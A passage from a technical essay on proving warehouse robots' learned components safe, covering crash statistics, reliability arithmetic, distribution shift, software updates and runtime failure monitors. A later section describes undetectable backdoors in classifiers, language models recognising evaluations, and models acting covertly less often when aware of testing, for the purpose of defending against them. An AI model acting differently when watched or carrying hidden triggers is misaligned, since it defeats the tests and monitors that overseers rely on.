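Waymo chose the methods behind its own figures, although it publishes the data for others to check. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS removed duplicate and irrelevant reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes overall than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer with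 injuries. The results varied a lot by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

There is still too little evidence to draw a conclusion about deaths. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, and it does not report deaths separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would die over 271 million miles of human driving. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles required. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the software was not at fault. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a man died in Dallas in August after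 a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 10.9 million hours. They had three serious crashes in that time, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that the average rate is below one per million hours. A record of this size could therefore support a claim at the least strict end of SIL 2. The comparison is loose, because an integrity level covers every dangerous failure of a safety function, while Waymo's figure covers only crashes in which someone was badly hurt, whoever caused them.

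The record is an average over several cities and many software versions. It leaves out freeways, and Waymo notes that none of its cities in the comparison gets appreciable snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). An average can also hide a fault that appears only in unusual places. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several reports of its cars driving past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

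Waymo didn't have this record when it first let its cars drive without anyone at the wheel. It describes the figures as a check made afterwards, and says it uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready. A warehouse integrator must also decide without such a record, since the robot has to be safe enough on its first day.

### Starting from partial confidence

These numbers may be larger than necessary, because the integrator usually knows something about the component already. An ordinary Bayesian calculation could use that knowledge, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend such a detailed prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only a belief they can defend, considers every prior consistent with it, and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

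Suppose that the integrator is 90 per cent confident that the stopping function fails no more than once in ten million hours, and has no opinion about how the other 10 per cent is distributed. The target is still one failure in a million hours. The worst prior compatible with this belief puts the 90 per cent exactly at one in ten million and the 10 per cent just above one in a million, where a bad component would be hardest to expose. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the confidence that the component meets the target is at least

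$$\frac{0.9\, e^{-t_0/10^7}}{0.9\, e^{-t_0/10^7} + 0.1\, e^{-t_0/10^6}}$$

This reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 830,000 hours, or 35 days for 1,000 robots, compared with 125 days for the classical method. The saving depends heavily on the initial belief. An integrator who starts with 50 per cent confidence needs about 3.3 million hours, slightly more than with the classical method.

The belief must also concern a failure rate well below the target. If the integrator is 90 per cent confident only that the component meets the target, the worst-case prior puts 90 per cent of the probability exactly at the target and the remaining 10 per cent just above it. Failure-free running cannot distinguish two rates that close, so the confidence stays at 90 per cent however long the test lasts.

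The method shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior, but the prior also needs evidence. The obvious source is the supplier's past products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an observer who knows nothing else should give the next attempt a probability of success of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes out of eight would justify a probability of 90 per cent. But "success" means that a product failed less than once in ten million hours, and demonstrating that would take 30 million hours for each product. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. With neural networks, a different set of training images might be enough to make two projects dissimilar.

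Partial confidence is easier to justify for a simple monitor than for the detector. A short program that compares two distances might well have no design faults. Suppose the integrator is 90 per cent sure of this, and the monitor then runs for 3 million hours without failing. Under the worst prior compatible with that belief, the chance that a design fault will make the monitor fail at least once in the fleet's first 5 million hours is 3.6 per cent. For someone with no prior knowledge, it would be 62.5 per cent. If the test lasted only 100,000 hours, the worst-case chance would still be 9.1 per cent, barely less than the integrator's initial 10 per cent doubt.

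### Counting near misses

Smaller mistakes are more common than dangerous failures, so a tester can learn about them much sooner. In the warehouse, the integrator could count every lapse in which the detector lost track of a packer for half a second, whether or not the arm was moving. If one lapse in a thousand led to a dangerous failure, the detector could have a lapse every thousand hours and still meet the target. Demonstrating that rate would take 3,000 hours without a lapse, which a fleet of 1,000 robots would complete in three hours.

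To show from experience that no more than one lapse in a thousand becomes dangerous, the integrator would have to observe about 3,000 lapses without a dangerous failure. At one lapse per thousand hours, that would take about 3 million hours, as long as the test the method was meant to replace.

Counting near misses therefore saves time only when the ratio comes from another source. The integrator can use the arm's speed and how far a packer can walk in half a second to calculate which lapses could have led to contact. It can also stage trials, switching the detector off for half a second with a dummy in the aisle, as often as it likes.

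Borrowing the ratio from a different kind of system is risky, as Waymo's figures show. In the human benchmark that Waymo uses, about 6 per cent of injury crashes are serious or fatal. At that ratio, about ten of the roughly 180 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars would have been serious or fatal, but only about three were. The human ratio overestimated the number of serious crashes here, but a borrowed ratio could underestimate it for another system. The reduction in crashes also varied by type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent. Similarly, a robot that rarely bumps into anyone might still fail badly in the few cases where its arm is moving fast.

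### Proven in use

A supplier may argue that its detector has already worked for years in customers' warehouses, so nobody needs to repeat the test. IEC 61508 allows for this argument. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the figures from an advisory annex to the standard. For a function in continuous use, SIL 2 requires 30 million failure-free hours at 95 per cent confidence and 46 million at 99 per cent. These figures follow from the same arithmetic as the table above, applied to the strict end of the SIL 2 range.

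Daniels and Tudor think that engineers should not use such arguments for most software. The calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same every hour, and they give examples where it isn't. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without failure for 35,040 hours, from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. A counter with a maximum of 65,535 works until it has to count one higher. These examples don't apply to a neural network that processes each image separately, but they do apply to the ordinary code around it, which tracks people from frame to frame and reads a clock.

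Their objection to adding up hours from many machines is more serious for the warehouse. Statistically, a million copies running for one hour are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, but the million copies all run during the same hour. A thousand robots that complete their 3 million hours between April and August never work in low winter sun or the Christmas rush. If a certain angle of sunlight blinds the detector, it may do so in every warehouse in the same week. An integrator should therefore count the seasons, buildings and kinds of stock covered, as well as the hours.

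Even people who accept the method require that the earlier users ran the same version on the same hardware, under the same conditions of use, and that someone recorded the failures. Recording failures is particularly hard for a person detector, because when it misses someone who is out of the arm's reach, nothing happens and nobody writes it down. If users record only one dangerous miss in ten, 30 million hours without a recorded miss are only as strong evidence as 3 million hours with complete records. A supplier could improve the record by installing a second sensor at some sites and comparing its output with the detector's.

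Aviation has been warier than the process industries. According to Daniels and Tudor, the main standard for airborne software states that available methods for predicting software reliability do not give results that engineers can trust. Companies are pushing for aircraft makers to be allowed to use ready-made and open-source software based on its service history. Littlewood and Strigini are more open to statistics, because nobody can predict when a program will receive an input that makes it fail, but they too are cautious about relying on past success. American telephone exchanges reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

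### Simulated hours

A computer can run thousands of simulated warehouses at once, so 3 million simulated hours are easy to obtain. Butler and Finelli accept that testing faster than real time could in principle demonstrate very low failure rates for systems that receive inputs only rarely. A robot's detector processes many images a second, but people appear in them only a few times an hour, and a simulator can skip the empty aisles in between.

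Simulation is most useful for exposing a bad system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. Autoware Universe had only six of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also found previously unknown dangerous situations. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 32,000 miles are enough to measure a crash rate that high to within 20 per cent.

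It is much harder to show in simulation that a system is good, because the simulator has faults as well. The real failure rate is the rate of failures that the simulator can reproduce plus the rate of failures whose causes it omits. A billion simulated hours without a failure would put the first rate below one in 300 million hours, but would provide no evidence about the second, which might include failures caused by condensation on the lens or a packer carrying a mirror. Only real operation can put a limit on the second rate, and that limit again depends on the number of real hours. The integrator can reduce the number of omitted causes by comparing simulated and real trials, but cannot know when none remain.

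Simulation can still provide evidence about outcomes that are too rare to count. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is better evidence about deaths than Waymo's mileage can yet provide. But people caused all of these crashes, so the simulations cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

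### Asking less of the component

None of these replies makes a rate of one in a million hours easy to demonstrate for a detector that is people's only protection. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British guidance for nuclear power stations took this approach when they wrote. Assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence, and any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms.

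An integrator can realistically test for a modest target. If other safeguards allow the detector to miss one packer in a thousand, 3,000 encounters without a miss give 95 per cent confidence that it meets that target. A team that stages one encounter every two minutes would finish in 100 hours, though it would have to vary the people, clothing and light as they vary in the real aisles. A single miss would raise the total to about 4,700 encounters. A small firm with one robot could still complete those in a few weeks, whereas almost no one could stage 30 million.

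## Whether the evidence survives a new site, an update or hidden behaviour

A team that stages 3,000 encounters without a miss has good evidence about one version of the person detector in one warehouse. That evidence may not hold when the integrator installs the robot in a second warehouse or the supplier sends an update, and it doesn't cover behaviour that the trials never triggered. Integrators can largely check a new site themselves, but they need the supplier's cooperation to manage updates, and they can't detect some kinds of hidden behaviour with any test.

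### Moved cameras and reworded instructions

Researchers have closely studied how new conditions affect vision-language-action models. They usually test these models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a Franka arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Good models succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see, so a model can score well by memorising movements.

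Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, created 10,030 variants of the same tasks by changing conditions such as the camera position, the lighting, the wording of the instructions and the arm's starting pose. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, and Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, have since published scores for newer models on the same variants. The table gives success rates in per cent for models trained only on the original versions of the tasks.

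| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | Light changed | Instruction reworded | Arm starts in another pose | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 85.0 | 58.8 | 6.0 | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 31.9 | Fei and colleagues |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 94.9 | 83.9 | 60.8 | Ma and colleagues |
| OpenWAM-α | 99.3 | 33.8 | 97.0 | 88.0 | 76.1 | Liang and colleagues |
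| CogACT2 | 99.4 | 91.1 | 99.6 | 95.5 | 93.0 | Liang and colleagues |

A buyer who compared OpenWAM-α and CogACT2 on the original tasks would see a difference of 0.1 percentage points, but the difference is 57 points after the camera moves. How well a model copes with one kind of change is also a poor guide to how well it copes with another. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost only 1.6 points when the light changed, but its success rate fell to 9.8 per cent when the camera moved.

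Some models did well on reworded instructions partly because they ignored them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters and got nearly the same movement. They also removed the salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle had been. A packer who tells such a robot to leave a carton alone can't count on the instruction having any effect.

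Newer models have improved unevenly. CogACT2 handles new camera positions well, and on the LIBERO-PRO tests it succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time with paraphrased instructions. But it succeeded only 32.7 per cent of the time when the objects were in new places and 33.5 per cent when the task itself changed, and these were the best scores among the models Liang and colleagues compared. Most such failures would hurt nobody, but an arm that reaches for where a carton used to be could hit a packer now standing there.

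The robot itself may also differ slightly from one warehouse to the next. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's set-up, including the camera mounts, the calibration between camera and arm, the controller's command rate and the wear on the gripper pads. Across eight models, the success rate was 93.2 per cent with the original set-up, 76.7 per cent at the middle of five levels of change and 50.9 per cent at the highest. Only the smallest changes, such as twisting the camera by 2 degrees, did little harm.

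Extra training on varied images protected a model against some of these changes but not others. With a twisted camera, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with this training averaged 86.7 per cent, and the ordinary version averaged 70.1 per cent. The two versions did about equally badly with a calibration error, which leaves the images unchanged but sends the arm in slightly the wrong direction. Calibration errors hardly affected X-VLA, a model that outputs the position the gripper should reach instead of the next small step, but it averaged only 29.5 per cent when the camera moved.

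An integrator can reduce these risks without the supplier's help. It can mount the camera on a rigid bracket, measure its position and calibration in the second warehouse, and repeat a short set of trials there and again whenever a trolley knocks the camera. The trials should combine changes, because Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success more than their separate effects would predict. For example, if dim light cut a robot's success rate to 90 per cent of its usual level and a moved camera cut it to 60 per cent, both together would probably cut it to below the 54 per cent obtained by multiplying the two.

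If the trials go badly, the usual remedy is more training, which may require the supplier's help. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with the arm in a new starting pose.

### A separate estimate for each situation

The situation-dependent guarantees in *CUBICS* rest on a separate estimate for each situation, meaning one combination of conditions such as fog at dusk. If a detector has found $r$ people in a situation and missed $m$, then

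$$\text{estimated detection rate} = \frac{r+1}{r+m+2} \qquad\qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+m+2}$$

With no observations, the estimate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. As evidence accumulates, the estimate approaches the observed rate and the uncertainty approaches zero. If an observation could belong to more than one situation, the method splits it between them. For example, if there is an 80 per cent chance that it was raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

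*CUBICS* tried this on a detector trained on driving images. The detector found 65.3 per cent of the people in the test images overall and 65.0 per cent in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found five out of 22, for an estimate of 25 per cent. Under the formula's assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 44 per cent, so the weakness is probably real, unless most of the 22 people came from a few similar images. These rates don't measure danger, because a distant pedestrian half hidden behind a van counts as much as one directly in front of the car.

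Estimating miss rates separately for different lighting conditions can help predict how a detector will do at a new site. Suppose the warehouse detector misses 0.05 per cent of packers in bright aisles and 1 per cent in dim ones. In the first warehouse, 5 per cent of encounters happen in dim light, so the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or just under 0.1 per cent, which meets a limit of one in a thousand. In the second warehouse, 40 per cent of encounters happen in dim light, so the same detector would miss 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.43 per cent, more than four times the limit. The integrator could discover this with a light meter before moving the robot, and then install more lamps.

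The method works only for situations that someone has defined, and the number of tests needed grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 situations, and staging 3,000 encounters in each would take about three million in total. Engineers therefore have to decide which conditions matter, and the supplier's training records can help them choose.

### The crossing lorry at Williston

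A component can also fail because its user relies on it for something its designers never intended. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on a highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer and the driver died (US National Transportation Safety Board, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017). Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. Habib reports in *Investigation PE 16-007* that the automatic emergency braking system gave no warning and did not engage, and that the driver took no action.

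Mobileye, which had supplied technology for Autopilot, said in a statement published by Electrek that emergency braking systems of that generation were meant to avoid rear-end collisions and were not designed to react to a vehicle crossing from the side. Mobileye planned to add that capability in 2018. According to eWeek's *Tesla, Mobileye End Partnership Following Fatal Crash*, Tesla instead said that the system had difficulty telling the white side of the lorry from an overhead sign.

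The two explanations would call for different remedies. If Tesla was right, the system failed to recognise an object, and better training might have helped. But if Mobileye was right, the braking worked as designed, and even a perfect record in rear-end tests would have been irrelevant to this crash. The NTSB found, according to Automotive Fleet, that the car's automation was neither designed nor able to identify the crossing lorry, which is closer to Mobileye's account.

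The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It added that the car's design had allowed this, according to Goldin's *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*. It also warned that drivers may go on misusing such systems unless the systems can be used only in the conditions they were designed for. Mobileye ended its relationship with Tesla that year, and its chairman told Reuters, in a report carried by Fortune (2016), that Autopilot was "not designed to cover all possible crash situations in a safe manner".

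The warehouse could have the same kind of mismatch. If the supplier designed the detector to find people walking towards the camera, it may be poor at detecting a hand coming in from the side. The integrator can test this once someone thinks of it, but a written statement of the intended use would prompt someone to check before anyone was hurt. The integrator can also act on the NTSB's warning without help. If the supplier's claims hold only above 50 lux, a cheap light sensor can stop the arm whenever the aisle is darker than that. Recognising other unfamiliar conditions while the robot works is much harder.

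### A new version is a new component

When a supplier corrects a conventional program, an engineer with the source code can see which lines changed and focus testing on whatever depends on them. Retraining a model can change millions of weights at once, and the integrator sees only a new file, or nothing at all if the supplier hosts the model. The supplier might report better detection of kneeling people, but that is not evidence that the detector still finds people on ladders. Without information about what changed, the integrator has to treat the new version as a new component.

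The integrator doesn't have to start from nothing, though. In regression testing, engineers rerun old tests to find out whether an update has broken anything that used to work. This is cheap for a detector, because the integrator can play the same recordings to both versions. Suppose it replays 10,000 recorded encounters with these results:

| | New version detects the person | New version misses the person |
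|---|---|---|
| **Old version detects the person** | 9,925 | 25 |
| **Old version misses the person** | 35 | 15 |

The old version missed 50 people and the new one misses 40, but this is weak evidence that the update is an improvement. Of the 60 encounters on which the versions disagree, the new one detects the person in 35 and the old one in 25. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The 25 people whom only the new version misses matter more than the totals. If most of them are on ladders, the integrator should reject the update for any aisle with ladders, even though the new version misses fewer people overall.

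A clean result has limits too. If the new version missed nobody whom the old one had detected, the integrator could be 95 per cent confident that such new misses occur in fewer than three in 10,000 encounters like the recorded ones. For a fleet of a thousand robots that each meet ten people an hour, this would still allow up to three new misses an hour. The recordings also lose their value as a test if the supplier trains on them. Replay can't test the model that moves the arm, so that model needs fresh trials.

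Qin, Luan and colleagues, in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose a fuller procedure for robots whose skills come as replaceable software modules. A new version has to pass four compatibility checks before it can control the robot:

- **Interface:** can the rest of the robot's software still call the module as before?
- **Policy:** do the robot's existing rules still constrain it sufficiently?
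- **Behaviour:** does it act in new ways that could be unsafe?
- **Recovery:** do the safe stop, the fallback and the return to the old version still work?

The new version first runs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. It then runs in shadow mode, where it receives the robot's live inputs but has no control over the robot. If it passes, it replaces the old version under monitoring. If problems appear later, the system rolls back to the previous version. In the warehouse, a new detector could run in shadow mode beside the old one for a month, and the integrator could review every case where their outputs differ.

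Qin and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of upgrades and 15 runs. When the robot installed every upgrade, it completed 72.9 per cent of its tasks, but by the last round 60 per cent of activations were unsafe. With the full procedure, it completed 67.4 per cent and had no unsafe activations. Shadow running revealed 40 per cent of the regressions that the sandbox had missed. When a new version's behaviour drifted after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8 per cent of cases.

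The procedure clearly beat installing every upgrade, though with a loss of 5.5 percentage points in task success. But even if the rounds were independent, seeing no unsafe activations in 90 upgrade rounds would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The researchers also chose the four kinds of faulty upgrade that the checks had to catch, and a real supplier's mistake may fit none of them. About one rollback in five failed, so an integrator couldn't rely on rollback to protect people. Even a successful rollback restores only the software and can't undo an injury to a packer whom the arm has already hit.

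Shadow running suits a detector better than a model that controls an arm. The robot doesn't carry out the shadow model's commands, so the model chooses its second movement from a scene that its first movement would have changed. The integrator can reject obviously dangerous commands, but needs a simulator or a closed aisle to see the model attempt a whole task.

None of this works unless the supplier identifies each version, gives notice of changes and keeps the old version available. A customer that installs the detector on its own computer can decline an update, but then misses any corrections. A customer of a hosted model can't return to a version that the supplier has withdrawn. The integrator should settle these points in the purchase contract.

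### Behaviour that tests do not trigger

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of software that behaved well only during tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

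More laboratory tests of the same kind would never have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and they didn't need the source code. Other engineers later found the test-recognising logic by analysing the software, as Contag and colleagues describe in *How They Did It* (2017). Finding such logic in a neural network would be much harder.

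An integrator can copy the on-road method by comparing staged trials with ordinary work. Suppose the arm comes too close to a person in two of 1,000 staged approaches, but in 20 of 1,000 approaches during ordinary shifts. The staged trials then don't represent the work, whether because the supplier cheated or because everyone in the trials wore the same bright vest. To make the comparison fair, the integrator should measure the distance with an independent sensor in both cases. The integrator should also remove signs of a test from the inputs, such as file names or a special customer account, because the supplier of a hosted model could otherwise give testers a different version.

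Comparing tests with ordinary use has its own limit, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues established in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone who knows the trigger can set off. They proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "person" and "no person") so that nobody who can only query the model can feasibly find any input on which it differs from the honest version. Someone who knows the secret can still change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

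The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography, and that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power. It also assumes a trainer who wants to deceive, so it isn't evidence that any robot supplier has done this. The theorem covers exact digital inputs and doesn't establish that a trigger would still work when a moving camera captures it.

The theorem also implies that if no feasible search can find an input that triggers the backdoor, ordinary warehouse images will almost never trigger it by accident. Such a backdoor is therefore a danger only if someone deliberately uses it. An integrator can ignore it when assessing ordinary conditions, such as packers kneeling in dim light, but cannot rule it out by testing if sabotage is a concern.

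Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple kinds of network and under a further cryptographic assumption, a backdoor can stay undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. Evidence about the people and process behind the network can still reduce the risk. For example, the supplier could show who had access to the training or let an independent party carry it out.

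A general-purpose model might also recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave language models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a group of people. Both did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on transcripts of a chat. Suppliers have since released much more capable models, so 0.83 is probably a low estimate for today's best.

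Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and some evidence suggests that it can. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenAI models that sometimes acted covertly, for instance by withholding information from their users. The models acted covertly less often when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test, and the experiment indicated that this awareness was a cause of the difference.

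Both studies used text, not robots. A person detector that only outputs positions has no evident way to reason about whether someone is testing it. A general-purpose model that controls an arm might be able to, and simulated images are probably easier to tell from real ones than test transcripts are from real conversations. An integrator who uses such a model should give more weight to its record on ordinary working shifts than to its simulator scores.

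Ordinary shifts may still not include the one occasion when the model behaves differently. The supplier can check the model's reasoning and internal signals, which the integrator can't see, for signs that it has recognised a test. The integrator can make sure the laser scanner and the brakes take no commands from the model, so they work the same way whether or not it has recognised a test.

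## Whether a monitor can catch dangerous failures in time

A runtime monitor runs during every shift, so it can catch a failure that no test triggered. To protect a packer, it has to raise the alarm before the robot's arm reaches her, rarely stop the robot unnecessarily, and keep working when the component it checks fails. Monitors that measure a robot's speed or its distance from an obstacle can meet these requirements for hazards their sensors detect. Monitors that try to recognise when a learned component is going wrong do well in some simulations, but their results on real robots are far from good enough for them to be a packer's only protection.

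### Inputs, outputs and physical effects

An input monitor checks whether the component faces conditions like those in its training data. The usual method is out-of-distribution detection, which measures how far a new image lies from the training images. Two pictures of the same aisle can differ in most of their pixels, so engineers compare features, the numbers that a neural network computes to summarise an image. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

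$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the new image's list of features, $\mu$ is the average list for the training images, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, $d$ is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the training images have an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, an image with a brightness of 130 has $d^2 = 9$. If the standard deviation were 30, $d^2$ would be 1.

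A supplier can calculate this from the component's own features and training images. A black-box customer has neither, but could use a separate open-source image network to compare each new image with those from its acceptance trials. That would show whether the scene resembles those in the trials, though not whether it is difficult for the component. Al-Refai and colleagues note that ISO 21448 emphasises this kind of check, in which the system should detect that it has left its operating domain and fall back safely.

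However, unfamiliar conditions are not always dangerous. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAFE* that general-purpose robot models are supposed to handle new tasks, so treating every unfamiliar scene as a failure is too strict. Treating every familiar scene as safe is worse for the packer, because a detector can miss her when she kneels in ordinary light in an aisle that looks normal.

An output monitor checks the component's answers, most simply by testing whether they are plausible. At ten images a second, a walking packer moves about 16 centimetres between images, so if the detector loses her in the middle of the aisle, it has almost certainly made a mistake. This test doesn't help if the detector never found her. Another version compares the answers of two detectors, or several answers from the same model, and treats disagreement as a warning. Some planners also write out their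 reasoning, which a monitor can read. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal, because models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

An uncertainty wrapper surrounds a closed model and estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong. The integrator measures conditions such as light, blur and dirt on the lens in a large set of labelled encounters. A decision tree then sorts the encounters into groups with similar error rates, and the wrapper stores a cautious upper limit on the error rate for each group. Suppose the detector missed three of 3,000 people in bright light with a clean lens, and 12 of 400 in dim light with a dirty one. With 95 per cent confidence, the miss rates are below about 0.26 per cent and 5 per cent. The robot could then work at full speed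 in the first group of conditions and slow down in the second. The wrapper needs no access to the model but, like the estimates in *CUBICS*, it can only account for conditions that someone has measured.

Monitors of physical effects measure what the robot does, not how the component reasons, so they also need no access to its internals. Joint sensors measure the arm's speed, the laser scanner measures distance, and force sensors or motor currents reveal contact. Engineers can often verify these monitors by conventional means. A force monitor reacts only after the arm has touched someone, so it is useful only when the arm moves slowly. If the brakes decelerate the arm at 2.5 m/s², an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 1 cm while braking, but one moving at 1 m/s travels 20 cm.

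### Recognising a failing arm model

The vision-language-action model that moves the arm is harder to check than the person detector, because many different movements can be correct. Gu and colleagues found that when such models fail, their internal features tend to fall in the same region regardless of the task. They trained a small network to turn these features into a failure score at every step. On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, the better version scored 0.78 at separating failed runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best alternative they tested scored 0.74.

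A detector raises an alarm when its failure score exceeds a threshold. Many of these detectors use conformal prediction to set the threshold from a sample of successful runs. In a simple version, the engineers record the highest failure score in each of 99 successful runs and use the 95th lowest as the threshold. A new successful run then has at most a 5 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, but the method does not limit how many failures the detector misses. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that the false-alarm guarantee covers a whole run, not each check, and assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the sample, which roughly means that they come from the same conditions.

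Moving to a second warehouse could break that assumption, and even modest changes can matter. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set several monitors to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on one set of simulated runs and tested them on another. A simple monitor that counted the time since the arm's last noticeable movement gave false alarms in about 7 per cent of successful runs, while one modelled on SAFE averaged 26.5 per cent.

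The way a monitor is trained can also make its alarms mistimed. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) observe in *FailureSpot* that SAFE labels every moment of an unsuccessful run as a failure, including the beginning, when the robot is still behaving normally. In their examples, SAFE's alarms came too early or too late. Their own detector learns from labels for individual moments. To reduce the labeling work, they ask people to label only the runs where the detector is least certain.

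The most detailed alarms come from MIND, a monitor that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. It separates a model's activations into features with names such as "gripper closing next" and "bowl grasped". If "gripper closing next" is active but no feature indicates that the gripper is near the bowl, the alarm can report that the model is closing the gripper too early. In simulation with the π0.5 model, MIND caught 99 per cent of failures and gave false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs. On a real robot putting a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught eight of 11 failures with one false alarm. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. In a cup-stacking task, it caught every failure on the second cup and none on the first.

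SAFE, FailureSpot and MIND all read the model's internals, so a black-box customer cannot run them. The customer may still be able to use the model's plans. Many arm models plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. π0, for example, planned 50 movements at a time in the FailureSpot tests and executed five. Each new plan therefore overlaps with the previous one, and a model in trouble often keeps changing its mind. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, measure this by averaging the squared differences between the two plans:

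$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{nD}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert a_i^{\text{old}} - a_i^{\text{new}} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of overlapping steps and $D$ is the number of values that describe each movement. If the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres and the new one puts it at 10, 12 and 15, the disagreement is 0.33. A new plan of 4, 20 and 9 would raise the disagreement to about 42. ActProbe also measures the size of the planned movements, because oversized corrections often precede a failure.

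In the first quarter of simulated runs on unfamiliar tasks, ActProbe scored between 0.71 and 0.76, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for one version of SAFE. On a real humanoid, ActProbe was right in 11 of 24 trials, one fewer than expected by chance, and the SAFE version was right in five. Both were trained in simulation on a different robot, so training on the real one might help a good deal.

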